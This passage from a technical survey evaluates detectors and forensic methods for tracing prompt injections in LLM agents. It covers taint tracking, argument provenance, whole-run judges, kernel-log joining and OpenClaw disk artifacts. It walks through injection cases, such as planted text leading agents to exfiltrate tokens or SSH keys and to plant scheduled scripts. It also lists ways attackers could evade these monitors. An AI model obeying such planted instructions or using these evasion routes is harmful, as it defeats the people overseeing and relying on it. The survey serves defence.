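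The paper applies a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 to "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the harmless control scenarios, the program used information about which runs were harmless, and its precision would be lower in a company where nobody marks runs as safe in advance.

The labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what the agent did. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 drove the agents. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger models refusing the planted instruction before they reach a sink. The benchmark counts such a run as a path that the auditor missed, so the recall figure combines refusals by the agent with errors by the auditor. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines a related problem in agents that use a calculator, namely whether the trace contained the right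 evidence for the label that an automated detector gave it.

The 400 scenarios are also less varied than readers might expect from that number, because all 20 frameworks share a set of templates. Two authors independently reviewed every template before scoring, but they do not report how often they agreed.

The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and a query to the judge uses 457 tokens on average. This overhead is low enough that a company could probably audit every trace it keeps.

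NeuroTaint and FIDES get nearly the same scores on benchmarks from other groups. InjecAgent tests whether agents obey instructions planted in tool results. On its basic version, NeuroTaint's F1 was 0.994 and FIDES's was 0.993. On an enhanced version, they were 1.000 and 0.999. Both scored 0.760 on 79 injection-like cases from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use.

The large gap therefore appears only on TaintBench, which was built by the same team as NeuroTaint. One legitimate reason is that the other two benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than influence. But TaintBench covers the same three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, and it can't include kinds of attack that the team didn't think of.

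### The comparison with FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a planner that tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness as the agent works and checks each proposed tool call against a policy before the call runs. FIDES can also hide untrusted text behind a variable name, which lets the model pass the text to a tool without reading it. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions, FIDES performed a wide range of tasks securely but was modestly less useful than unprotected agents.

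FIDES can decide whether to permit a flow without determining whether the untrusted text influenced the tool call. If an agent has read a stranger's page and then tries to send an email, a strict policy blocks the email whether or not the page influenced it. This is sensible for a system meant to prevent harm, because a sent email can't be recalled. TaintBench counts the block as a false alarm if the page had no effect, which probably explains most of the 94 false alarms in the table.

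The low recall is harder to explain, because under the basic labelling rule described earlier, FIDES should catch control influence within a single session. In this test it missed 23 of 40 cases. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, two of them browser agents, even though the scenarios came from the same templates. It had no false alarms in two other frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph.

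That pattern suggests trouble connecting FIDES to particular frameworks more than a weakness in its design. Without the four silent frameworks, its recall rises to 108 of 160 and its F1 to about 0.58. A program that flags every scenario would still have a higher F1, 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so FIDES is a poor baseline for comparison here.

NeuroTaint has an advantage in delayed reuse, where FIDES missed 25 of 30 cases because its labels didn't outlast the session. Otherwise, the comparison supports only the conclusion that labels designed to block risky flows are a poor way to determine afterwards what influenced an action. It doesn't show that FIDES protects agents badly. NeuroTaint can't stop a harmful action, such as sending an email, because it runs after the action has happened.

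### A test by another group

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested NeuroTaint and seven other methods on 100 successful attacks. Given the suspicious tool call, each method had to find both the log line where the planted text entered and the tool calls that made up the attack.

| Method | Recognised as an attack | Entry point found | Attack steps recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% |
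| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 51% |
| Codex, reading the raw log | 93% | 70% | 46% |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% |

NeuroTaint could detect that something had gone wrong but usually couldn't identify where it started. Codex was much better at finding the entry point without any special method, which is another result in favour of giving the plain log to a capable model.

The attacks in this test averaged four tool calls each, and the calls often passed no data to one another. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The release page tells the agent to register the attacker's access key and, later, to clear its working memory. The agent continues the user's task between these two steps. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so it contains nothing to compare with the page.

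AgentTracer works out which actions, targets and conditions the user's request allows, flags the tool calls that fall outside them, and uses the model's recorded reasoning to link those calls into a chain. It then follows the chain back to the outside text that began it. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls by time order instead, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74% in a separate sample. An agent that keeps no reasoning records would be harder to trace this way.

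These results deserve some of the same suspicion as those from TaintBench, because Yao and colleagues labelled the data themselves, rebuilt some of the rival methods from published descriptions, and found that their own tool performed best. NeuroTaint was designed to find the source of an attack, not to list every step, so the 40% is the more damaging figure.

The researchers placed the attacks in a history of 9,000 ordinary tool calls, about 3,000 for each call in a typical attack. Every search began from a call already known to be bad, so the experiment tests how well a method searches a long log but gives little evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm in one. In a separate test on 100 clean runs, which comes closer to measuring false alarms, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. It also flagged 25 steps in which the agent had strayed from the request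 with no attack involved. The researchers left those out, but an analyst would have to review them too. Including them raises the total to 38 of 394 steps, or 9.6%.

### Agent-Sentry and the source of each argument

Agent-Sentry, which treats unmatched sources as adversarial, traces individual arguments rather than whole tool calls. For each argument, it records the value, the earlier calls or user prompt that supplied it, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. In R5, it would link the recipient to the help page and the body to the database query, so an analyst could see that they came from different places.

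The agent reports these links itself. The model is instructed to name its sources with every call, and the software removes the added fields before the tool runs. These are therefore declared links, with the weaknesses described earlier, but Agent-Sentry checks some of them against the text. For example, if the model attributes an address to the user's request but the address appears word for word in an untrusted email, one of Agent-Sentry's measurements records the match.

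Links between retrieved content and tool calls in a trace make it possible to compute an argument's hop depth, which is the number of consecutive untrusted retrievals that led to it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier and request a quote. If the agent follows a link from a web search result to a supplier's page and sends the request to an email address on that page, the address has a hop depth of two.

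1. The agent searches the web using words from the request. The search words have depth 0.
2. It opens a page whose web address came from the search results. That web address has depth 1.
3. It sends an email to a recipient address printed on the page.

For the recipient address, the formula gives

depth = 1 + depth(web address) = 1 + (1 + depth(search words)) = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

*Agent-Sentry* describes a depth of two or more as the signature of a laundered injection, one that has passed through several untrusted retrievals before reaching the action. The supplier enquiry has the same depth but is ordinary work, so depth is useful only when compared with what the agent normally does. One version of the program makes this comparison, warning when the depth exceeds the highest value seen in harmless runs.

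Depth also doesn't measure control influence, where untrusted content affects which action the agent takes. If a planted page tells the agent to reset the account that the user named in the request, the account number has depth 0 because it came from the user. According to the paper, an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted tool, but the memory-clearing call in Yao and colleagues' example has no arguments.

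Agent-Sentry decides whether to allow a call in up to three stages. First, a classifier trained on past runs uses 17 features of the call, including its depth and the share of its arguments that came from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or above. It checks calls in between against a list of argument values from earlier harmless runs, and allows those whose values are familiar and came from trusted sources. A judge model decides the rest based on the user's request, the proposed call and excerpts from the untrusted text.

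One case in the paper shows why the source of a value matters. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to write to lily.white@gmail.com, so she is a proper recipient. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells the agent to email her. A list of approved addresses would have to treat her the same way in both cases. Agent-Sentry detects that the address in the second case came from a tool result and passes the call to the judge, which finds that the user never asked for an email.

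In harder cases, the judge's rule of thumb is to accept a value from a descriptive passage, such as the amount on a bill, and to treat a value from a passage that gives the AI orders as suspect. This would work badly on a help site, where every page consists of instructions and the planted procedure would look like the rest. The paper describes a similar gap for a fake invoice that matches a real one except for the account number.

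The program's results depend heavily on which runs it learned from. The new benchmark in the table has 5,380 recorded runs that the researchers generated for it. The older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, have 670 runs between them. The "rules" version replaces the trained classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written checks.

| Test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
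| New benchmark, classifier, tasks held back from training | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| New benchmark, rules, tasks held back | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Older benchmarks, classifier fitted on the new one | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Older benchmarks, rules fitted on the new one | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Older benchmarks, rules, some runs held back | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Older benchmarks, rules fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |

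The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row, which are the least informative about new runs. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the figure in the second column, so it ranges from 3.6% to 35.6%.

Much of the drop between benchmarks comes from how users phrase their requests. In the older benchmarks, a typical request is to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the file supplies the recipient and the amount. Requests in the new benchmark usually specify at least one of these, and the researchers argue that real users do the same. Okafor's request, "Please answer ticket T-4821", gives no such details, so a support desk would probably see results closer to the lower figures.

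The second column, which the paper calls "utility", measures completed tasks only indirectly. The researchers replayed recorded runs and counted those in which the program blocked nothing. They had kept harmless runs only if the agent finished the user's task, so every harmless run the program allowed was a completed task. They didn't test whether an agent could recover from a wrongful block by taking another route. They ran CaMeL, an earlier design that keeps planning strictly separate from untrusted text, live on the older benchmarks. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of only 31.0%.

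The judge model alone did nearly as well as the whole program. With carefully tuned instructions, it blocked 95.4% of attacks on the new benchmark and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, but those rates fell to 75.5% and 82.0% with untuned instructions. The earlier stages mainly save time, cutting the time per run from 2.4 seconds to about 0.07. Because of them, only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, which planted text might fool.

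### Judging the whole run at once

Some detectors label a whole run safe or unsafe without tracing a path from untrusted content to a tool call, on the theory that steps that look harmless alone, as R1 to R6 do, may look unsafe together. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses two copies of a language model. The first compresses the entire run into 16 learned vectors. The second takes both the run and those vectors as input and outputs a probability that the run is unsafe.

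Of the competing methods in the experiments, MAGE comes closest to working step by step, updating a short written memory as each step arrives. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on three sets of labelled agent records, with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model.

| Benchmark | TRACE | MAGE |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 91.6% | 83.1% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| R-Judge | 93.4% | 92.6% |

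The gap between TRACE and MAGE widened when Hong and colleagues increased the surrounding text to more than 8,000 words on a fourth benchmark, LongSafety. TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. A plausible reason is that MAGE has to select what to store before it is clear what will matter.

This is decent evidence for reading the whole run before deciding. It is weaker evidence against alerts based on single steps, because none of the four baselines in the main comparison judges each step without memory of the others. The LongSafety examples also differ somewhat from a hijacked agent's run. In one, most of the text is ordinary medical advice, and a few late passages reveal a plan to fake a fever.

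In a more direct comparison, *trajectory-judge* (2026) put known faults into agent runs. A judge model that read only the request and the final reply could not detect them, but the same model could when told to check each step. A chat transcript of run 58c1 might likewise contain only the request and the final reply.

Whole-run verdicts are still unreliable and omit information an analyst would want. *DriftNet* (2026) cites benchmark results in which frontier models reached an F1 of only 76.7% at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. It also notes that one existing scheme labels a run safe if the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it. An analyst would want to know about that run, because the page is still there for the next agent to read. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that people can't read TRACE's compressed vectors. An analyst can therefore use TRACE to find which run to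 open, but not which page to take down.

*AgentDrift* (2026) provides better data for testing this, with labels on every step. In one attack, the result of a routine loan-fee lookup at step 3 contains a planted policy, and at step 4 the agent adds a new payment beneficiary. The dataset has 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 legitimate runs that look suspicious, such as one in which a colleague asks the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

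### Rare attacks, persistent attackers and harmless influence

None of these experiments measures how often attacks occur in ordinary use. Half of the scenarios in TaintBench contain a real path, and 39% of the runs in Agent-Sentry's new benchmark are successful attacks. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of 200 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 8%, while the earlier example of low precision when attacks are rare assumed 1%. If attacks were as rare as in that example and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, an analyst would get about 855 false alarms for each real path NeuroTaint found. A company would need to audit a sample of its own runs to learn how often they contain attacks.

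The error rates would probably change in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) sets out to test detectors with rare attacks and unfamiliar tools. In one setting, it holds out a whole field of work so that no tool in the test appeared in training. More developers should test this way, because many evaluate their detectors on runs they generated themselves. *TraceAegis* (2025), for instance, introduced a detector along with a benchmark of two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for purchasing. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), that detector's F1 of more than 0.94 depended on labelled templates for each scenario, which a company with changing tools would have to keep rewriting.

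A real attacker can also try again after a failure, whereas a benchmark's attacks usually stay fixed. *PIPES* (2026), which presents a provenance-based defence, set the location and goal of each attack before evaluating any defence. This allows a clean comparison between defences, but the attacks don't adapt to the defence they face. Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks across three wordings of the planted text. That suggests the exact phrasing matters little, but all three wordings were standard and none was designed to beat Agent-Sentry.

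A determined attacker could try some fairly obvious ways around these designs. Planted text could tell the agent to leave out random strings, which would defeat NeuroTaint's marker. It could ask for several rounds of rewording, since NeuroTaint missed seven of 42 such cases even when nobody was trying to exploit its thresholds. It could also include remarks meant for the judge model. Agent-Sentry warns its own judge that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and then credit the value to the user. The paper also accepts that an attack can get through if it matches both the usual pattern of calls and the user's apparent intent. The planted procedure on H-112 comes close to doing both, because it is on topic and asks for the kind of email the agent sends all day.

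Finally, a path from a source to a sink is evidence of influence, which is often harmless, as with the genuine procedures on the help site. On ToolEmu, NeuroTaint's precision was 0.623, so more than a third of the cases it flagged were not unsafe by the benchmark's labels. To identify harmful influence, the analyst needs the records of authority described earlier, which NeuroTaint's inputs don't include.

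NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, and Cai and colleagues added a second judge to decide which of them a security filter should block. Claude Opus 4.6, in that role, blocked 179 of the 187 real paths and none of the 16 false ones. These scores don't measure whether the judge can separate harm from influence, because the researchers reused the labels for influence, so correctly letting a real but harmless path through counted as an error. They also instructed the judge to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data and listed topic overlap as a reason to let a case pass.

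## Joining agent traces to operating-system records of effects

The detectors in these experiments mostly work from recorded tool calls, which may leave out much of what happened. When an agent runs a shell command, the trace usually contains the command and its printed output. The command may have started other programs, read files, opened network connections or loaded code from elsewhere without printing anything about it.

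Suppose the support company also has a coding agent, and on Wednesday an engineer asks it to check the invoice-export feature. The agent runs `python3 check_export.py`, which prints "All checks passed". The script loads a helper file that an outsider has altered. The helper reads an access token from disk and connects to an unfamiliar server. The helper's code never entered the model's context, so the trace contains only a harmless-looking command and result.

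More logging inside the agent program wouldn't fix this. AlSayyad and colleagues patch common Python libraries so that the agent's web requests and database queries appear in its log, but the patches don't carry over to separate programs that the agent starts. The operating system handles process starts, file openings and network connections for every program on the machine, so it can record them all. Its records contain process numbers, file paths and network addresses, but no run ID, user request or tool call.

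Wong and Chen (2026) warn in *ExecWeave* against substituting agent traces for operating-system records, or the reverse. An analyst needs both, and a sound way to join them, because a command can appear in a trace without having run, and a system log can record a connection without showing which agent action led to it.

### Working backwards from a suspicious file

Investigators have reconstructed break-ins from operating-system events since the early 2000s. They start with a sign of the break-in, such as a file that shouldn't exist, and a program reads the event log backwards. It finds the process that wrote the file, then the files, connections and parent process that could have affected that process, and so on back to the point of entry. The program ignores anything that process read after writing the file.

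This works well for programs that do one job and exit. *ProTracer* (2016) explains that most audit logging treats each output of a long-running program as dependent on every earlier input. The list of possible causes therefore grows for as long as the program runs, which researchers call dependence explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a staged example in which a user with an email program and the Firefox browser open viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites over 29 minutes. One email linked to a malicious page, from which Firefox downloaded a trojan. The system log linked the trojan to Firefox, but the resulting graph contained 225 connections. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download wrongly identified a Google server as the source. Firefox loads several pages at once and queues file writes, so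 activity on 21 harmless connections came between the malicious page and the saved file.

Their program, BEEP, divides a process into units, each usually one pass through the loop in which a program receives and handles an event, such as a click or a request. All 94 long-running Linux programs they examined had such a loop. BEEP also records when one unit hands work to another through memory, since otherwise the saved file would lose its link to the page. In the Firefox case, the graph shrank from 354 edges to 23 and still included the phishing email. Across three staged attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%. An attacker may also target the division into units. *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks*, by Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, addresses this threat.

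### The agent as a long-running process

An agent's harness, like a browser, can stay open for days. If the support agent's process has handled 30 tickets since Monday and read 20 pages for each, the usual assumption that an output depends on every earlier input links its next email to 600 pages. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in existing system-level graphs, which represent a whole agent session as a single node.

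Agents do have one advantage over Firefox. Lee and colleagues had to work out the unit boundaries from compiled programs, whereas an agent trace already marks where each run and model call begins. If the analyst can match system events to the right run, the 600 candidate pages drop to about 20. (Those 20 are the over-linking problem within the model's context, which system records can't solve.)

### AgentSight

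AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes agents from outside their code. It is built on eBPF, a Linux technology for attaching small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another eBPF-based design and notes that code in the kernel is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with than code running beside the agent.

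AgentSight collects two streams. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them, where the text is still legible. It also collects process starts, file openings and network connections from the kernel. It then joins the streams using three signals:

- Process lineage: the agent started the process, directly or through other processes.
- Time: the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response.
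- Matching arguments: a filename, web address or command in the model's response also appears in a system event.

A second model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated goal.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues, who built a rival program, measured 1.7% to 4.5% on similar tasks, so the figure seems reliable.

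The evidence on detection is more limited, with only one case study on security. In it, a user asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the run as a probable attack. The other two case studies concerned performance. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six coding agents held one another up by locking shared files.

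Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". The kernel records which process started which, but matching by time or by text is an inference, and they don't report how often it is wrong.

### One join, step by step

The coding agent's trace shows the tool call `python3 check_export.py` on Wednesday at 10:02:07.310. The harness is process 3200. The machine's system log for the next half-second follows.

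| Time | Process | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07.318 | 4410 | 3200 | Starts a shell with the command from the trace |
| 10:02:07.325 | 4411 | 4410 | Starts `python3 check_export.py` |
| 10:02:07.371 | 4411 | 4410 | Loads `export_helper.py` |
| 10:02:07.402 | 4411 | 4410 | Reads `/srv/export/token` |
| 10:02:07.455 | 2950 | 812 | Connects to backup.example |
| 10:02:07.610 | 4411 | 4410 | Connects to 203.0.113.40 |

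With a 500-millisecond window, matching by time alone attaches all six events to the tool call. Process 2950 is the company's hourly backup and is unrelated to the agent. Choosing only the nearest connection would be worse, because the backup connected 145 milliseconds after the tool call and the script connected after 300. The analyst would blame the backup server and miss the server the script contacted, as in the Firefox example.

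According to the parent process numbers, the harness started process 4410, which started 4411, while the system's scheduler, process 812, started 2950. This links the script to the harness, but the harness may have been handling several runs at the time. The link to this tool call is exact only if the harness also recorded in the span that it started process 4410. The span should also include the machine's name and the process's start time, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

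Without that record, the analyst has to match the command itself. Wong and Chen use a cautious rule. For a command s in the trace, let K(s) be the set of recorded processes that fit the command and started within a short window, at most three seconds by default. Then

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means that the program draws no link. If an engineer had started the same script by hand during the window, K(s) would contain two processes and the program would leave the question open. Wong and Chen argue that a wrong link can do more damage than an admitted gap, because it can blame one agent for what another did.

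The rule fails when the log is incomplete. If the log had recorded only the engineer's process and missed the agent's, the program would have found exactly one candidate and linked to it. Wong and Chen's control tests produced this error, which they call false uniqueness.

A collector that takes periodic snapshots instead of recording each event often misses short processes. With snapshots every 20 milliseconds, Wong and Chen's collector caught a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. With snapshots every 500 milliseconds, it caught that process in none of 30 trials and one that lasted about 263 milliseconds in only 13 of 30. A script can read a token and send it in less than 263 milliseconds, so snapshots this far apart could miss it.

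Even the correct join doesn't prove that the script sent the token. The log shows that process 4411 read the file and then opened a connection, but not which bytes it sent. The company should replace the token anyway, since that takes little work.

### Effects that outlast the agent

Process lineage and time windows both fail when an agent leaves something for another program to run. In Bao and colleagues' main example, a compromised agent adds a script it has written to the machine's hourly schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker a remote shell. AgentSight can't connect the shell to the agent because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside any 500-millisecond window.

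AgentLoupe handles this by labelling each interaction with the model and keeping the label in the kernel. Child processes inherit the label, files receive it when a labelled process writes them, and any process that later opens those files receives it too. In the test, the scheduler received the label from the script, which linked it to the original request. In a second test, one session planted a command in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session ran it. The label on the file connected the two sessions.

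A new, independent prompt gets a new label with a pointer to the old one. This separates the requests, much as BEEP's units do, while keeping them linked.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that follows processes and ordinary files but doesn't read model traffic or record network connections. It also links each child process to its parent when the child exits, even if no data passed between them. The researchers accepted some false links to avoid losing short-lived helper processes.

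Labels that travel through files are prone to the label creep described earlier. Under Agent-Warden's rules, a backup program that reads one file from the agent becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. AgentLoupe lets users set expiry times and lists of things to ignore, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many false links remain or how many real ones it misses.

### Checking joined paths against policy with MAScope

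MAScope both joins the records and checks the resulting paths against policies. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a poster by Wei, Shen and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes how it combines messages between agents with kernel events in one graph. It aligns the two using synchronised clocks and shared identifiers, such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses. Paths through the graph must satisfy three policies: the actions must fit the user's request, confidential data must not reach unauthorised destinations, and each agent must keep to its role.

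In the poster's case study, a web agent downloads `config.pdf`, a code agent uses it to update a script, and a third agent runs the script, which sends the machine's private SSH key to an outside server. Each agent does roughly what it is supposed to do. MAScope follows the path from the PDF to the server and raises alerts for the first two policies. The poster gives no detection rates.

The full paper does. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Guardrails*, explain that MAScope ranks candidate paths before a model reviews the top ones. The score for a path of m events is

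Score = Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) · w(eᵢ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

where w(eᵢ) is higher for events that involve sensitive data, risky operations or untrusted destinations. The factor γ discounts events that happened long before the end of the path. This keeps attention on current threats, but it could push a delayed attack, such as the scheduled script, down the list.

The researchers staged ten attack scenarios in five applications and marked the malicious nodes and paths by hand.

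| | Real | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Complete paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

MAScope is therefore good at identifying the processes, files and addresses involved, but it recovers only a little over half of the complete paths. Wei and colleagues attribute some of the misses to how MAScope merges paths that meet at a shared node. In the scenario closest to the poster's case study, MAScope found one of three paths and five of nine nodes.

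According to the paper, removing the graph cuts node F1 from 85.3% to 21.9%. The results without the graph are identical to those for a baseline in which a GPT model simply reads the logs, so this appears to be the same comparison reported twice. The gap is much larger than in the debugging experiments described earlier, where a capable model did fairly well with a plain log.

Wei and colleagues also ran MAScope on 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, which have no operating-system records. It caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks but wrongly flagged 81 of the other 357 runs, or 22.7%. AlignmentCheck, a detector that used the same model and the same evidence, caught the same number of attacks and wrongly flagged 35 runs, or 9.8%. They suggest that MAScope needs system records to tell a successful attack from one that the agent only read about. Such records would probably help, but AlignmentCheck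 wrongly flagged fewer runs without them. A fairer test of the join would be to run MAScope on the same attacks with and without the kernel events, which the researchers didn't do.

Reviewing a scenario of about 2,000 log entries takes 52 to 197 seconds, depending on the model. That is acceptable for an investigation but too slow to stop a script that finishes in under a second.

### The cost of collection

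| Program | What it collects | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden | Kernel events for processes and files | 0.2–3.5% |
| AgentSight | Kernel events and model traffic | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | Kernel events and model traffic, with labels | 4.5–8.0% |
| ExecWeave | Periodic snapshots and file notifications | 62–409% |

The workloads differ, so the table is only a rough guide. AgentSight and AgentLoupe ran with real agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model. Wong and Chen used short programs that start many processes and write many files. Their largest slowdown was on a task that took 0.09 seconds without the collector, so much of it is probably start-up time, but a four-second task still took 62% longer with it. ExecWeave's snapshot collector also runs on Windows and macOS, though Wong and Chen measured it only on Linux. On Linux, a company would do better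 to record kernel events directly, which adds less overhead and misses fewer short-lived processes.

### Remote services and the reason for an action

System records would have added little to the investigation of run 58c1, because the support agent did its work through remote services. The kernel on the agent's own machine would have recorded encrypted connections to the database and the email service, but not the twelve customer records or the delivery to ledgerdesk.example. Wong and Chen describe the same limit for remote MCP servers, where local evidence can establish that the agent made a call but not what the server then did. The analyst needs the service's own log for that, as with message M-9037. Joining traces to system records is most useful for coding agents and other agents that run commands on machines the company controls.

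System records also don't show why an agent acted. As Li and colleagues point out, a file deletion produces the same low-level events whether the user asked for it or poisoned text caused it. AgentSight can add the text the model received, but the analyst would still need replay to find out which part influenced the action.

Wednesday's case is easier because the model made no decision about the token. It chose to run a script that the engineer would have wanted it to run, and the altered helper read the token. The system log shows that process 4411 loaded `export_helper.py` 31 milliseconds before reading the token. The analyst can therefore skip the replay and check the file's change history to find out who altered it.

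## Laboratory tests of reconstructing a run afterwards

Someone had to set up collection of the system logs and traces described so far before the run. An examiner who receives a disk weeks after an incident may have only the files that the agent software saved for its own use. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what those files contain for OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Li and colleagues attacked to test Agent-BOM.

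The researchers first read the source code to learn where the program keeps its data. They then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian Linux virtual machine and carried out ordinary actions one at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or having the agent start a subagent. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. Since they knew what they had typed, they could check that the files recorded it correctly.

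The resulting catalogue lists where examiners can look on any disk with a similar version of the program. The study involved no attack, and nobody had to work out unknown events, so it doesn't measure how often an examiner would reach the right conclusion.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Nearly all the useful files are in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Subject | Main records | Main difficulty |
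|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Settings file with dated backups; files that define the agent's persona; skills | The exact system prompt and tool descriptions may be missing |
| Knowledge | Daily memory notes, a curated memory file, a user profile and a search index | OpenClaw doesn't save the full context that the model received |
| Conversations | Session transcripts and uploaded files; Telegram messages include the sender's name and ID | The transcript also contains text that the user never saw |
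| Actions | Tool calls paired with their results; a history of scheduled jobs | The result of a call may not confirm its effect on an outside service |

The session transcripts contain the most information. Each line includes its own identifier and its parent's, and each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. For shell commands, the transcript may also give the exit code and running time.

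The examiner can use the latest backup from before an incident to find the settings in force at the time. Comparing two backups shows what changed.

Establishing what information the agent had is harder. OpenClaw sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted into the prompt, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this list could be missing or show only the latest state. An examiner can partly rebuild an old version of a memory file from the transcript, which includes the text of the agent's reads, writes and edits. But the transcript doesn't record changes that the user or an intruder made in a text editor. An examiner who has only the data kept by a default installation therefore can't be sure of restoring the exact input to a given step, which replay requires.

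The transcript may include the model's reasoning. Some providers return the full text, while others return a summary and an encrypted version that the examiner can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. They also warn that reasoning models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers, so even the full text may not show everything that influenced an answer.

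The user may not have seen that reasoning. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as final, without the reasoning or tool details. A transcript that shows the agent planning to send customer records therefore doesn't prove that the user knew about the plan.

### Delegated work and signs of tampering

When an OpenClaw agent delegates a task, the subagent's transcript can contain a message labelled as coming from the user, although the parent agent wrote it. An examiner who read only that file could blame a person for the agent's decision.

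The parent's transcript corrects this because it contains the call that started the subagent, including the task and the child session's identifier. The session index may also name the parent. If OpenClaw's cleanup has removed the index entry, the child's transcript often survives, and the examiner can still match the identifiers. A separate list of subagent runs is less reliable because OpenClaw by default clears entries 60 minutes after creating them.

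OpenClaw records tool calls in both the transcript and a separate runtime log, under the same identifiers. If the log contains a call that the transcript lacks, someone may have edited the transcript, though a crash between the two writes could presumably leave the same mismatch. Gruber and Hilgert released a program that makes this comparison automatically, but they don't report its error rate. Deleted sessions are easier to spot, since OpenClaw only renames the transcript and adds the time of deletion.

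The examiner has to collect the runtime logs quickly, because OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when its logger starts. After that, there may be no other record that would reveal edits to the transcript. An intruder who could write to both the log and the transcript could also change them to match, which is a reason to keep a tamper-evident copy elsewhere.

### Five kinds of evidence and the AutoGen study

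Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five "planes": reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. One file can belong to several planes, as the transcripts do. They intend the planes as a checklist, so that an examiner who has found the chat messages also looks for scheduled jobs and memory notes.

To check whether the list was complete, they compared it with the published findings of two earlier studies, one of the ChatGPT mobile app and one of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Every AI-specific item fitted into one of the planes, but this is weak support because the categories are broad. The ChatGPT app is not an agent, and neither study recovered reasoning or a structured record of tool actions. The evidence for the two planes most specific to agents therefore comes almost entirely from OpenClaw.

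Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) studied AutoGen in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*. They restored a Windows virtual machine to the same snapshot before each of three tasks: writing a program to count prime numbers, writing an advertising email for car insurance, and giving examples of code that might crash. One agent stood in for the user and another did the work. After the agents exchanged three messages, the researchers stopped the program and examined the memory, disk and network traffic.

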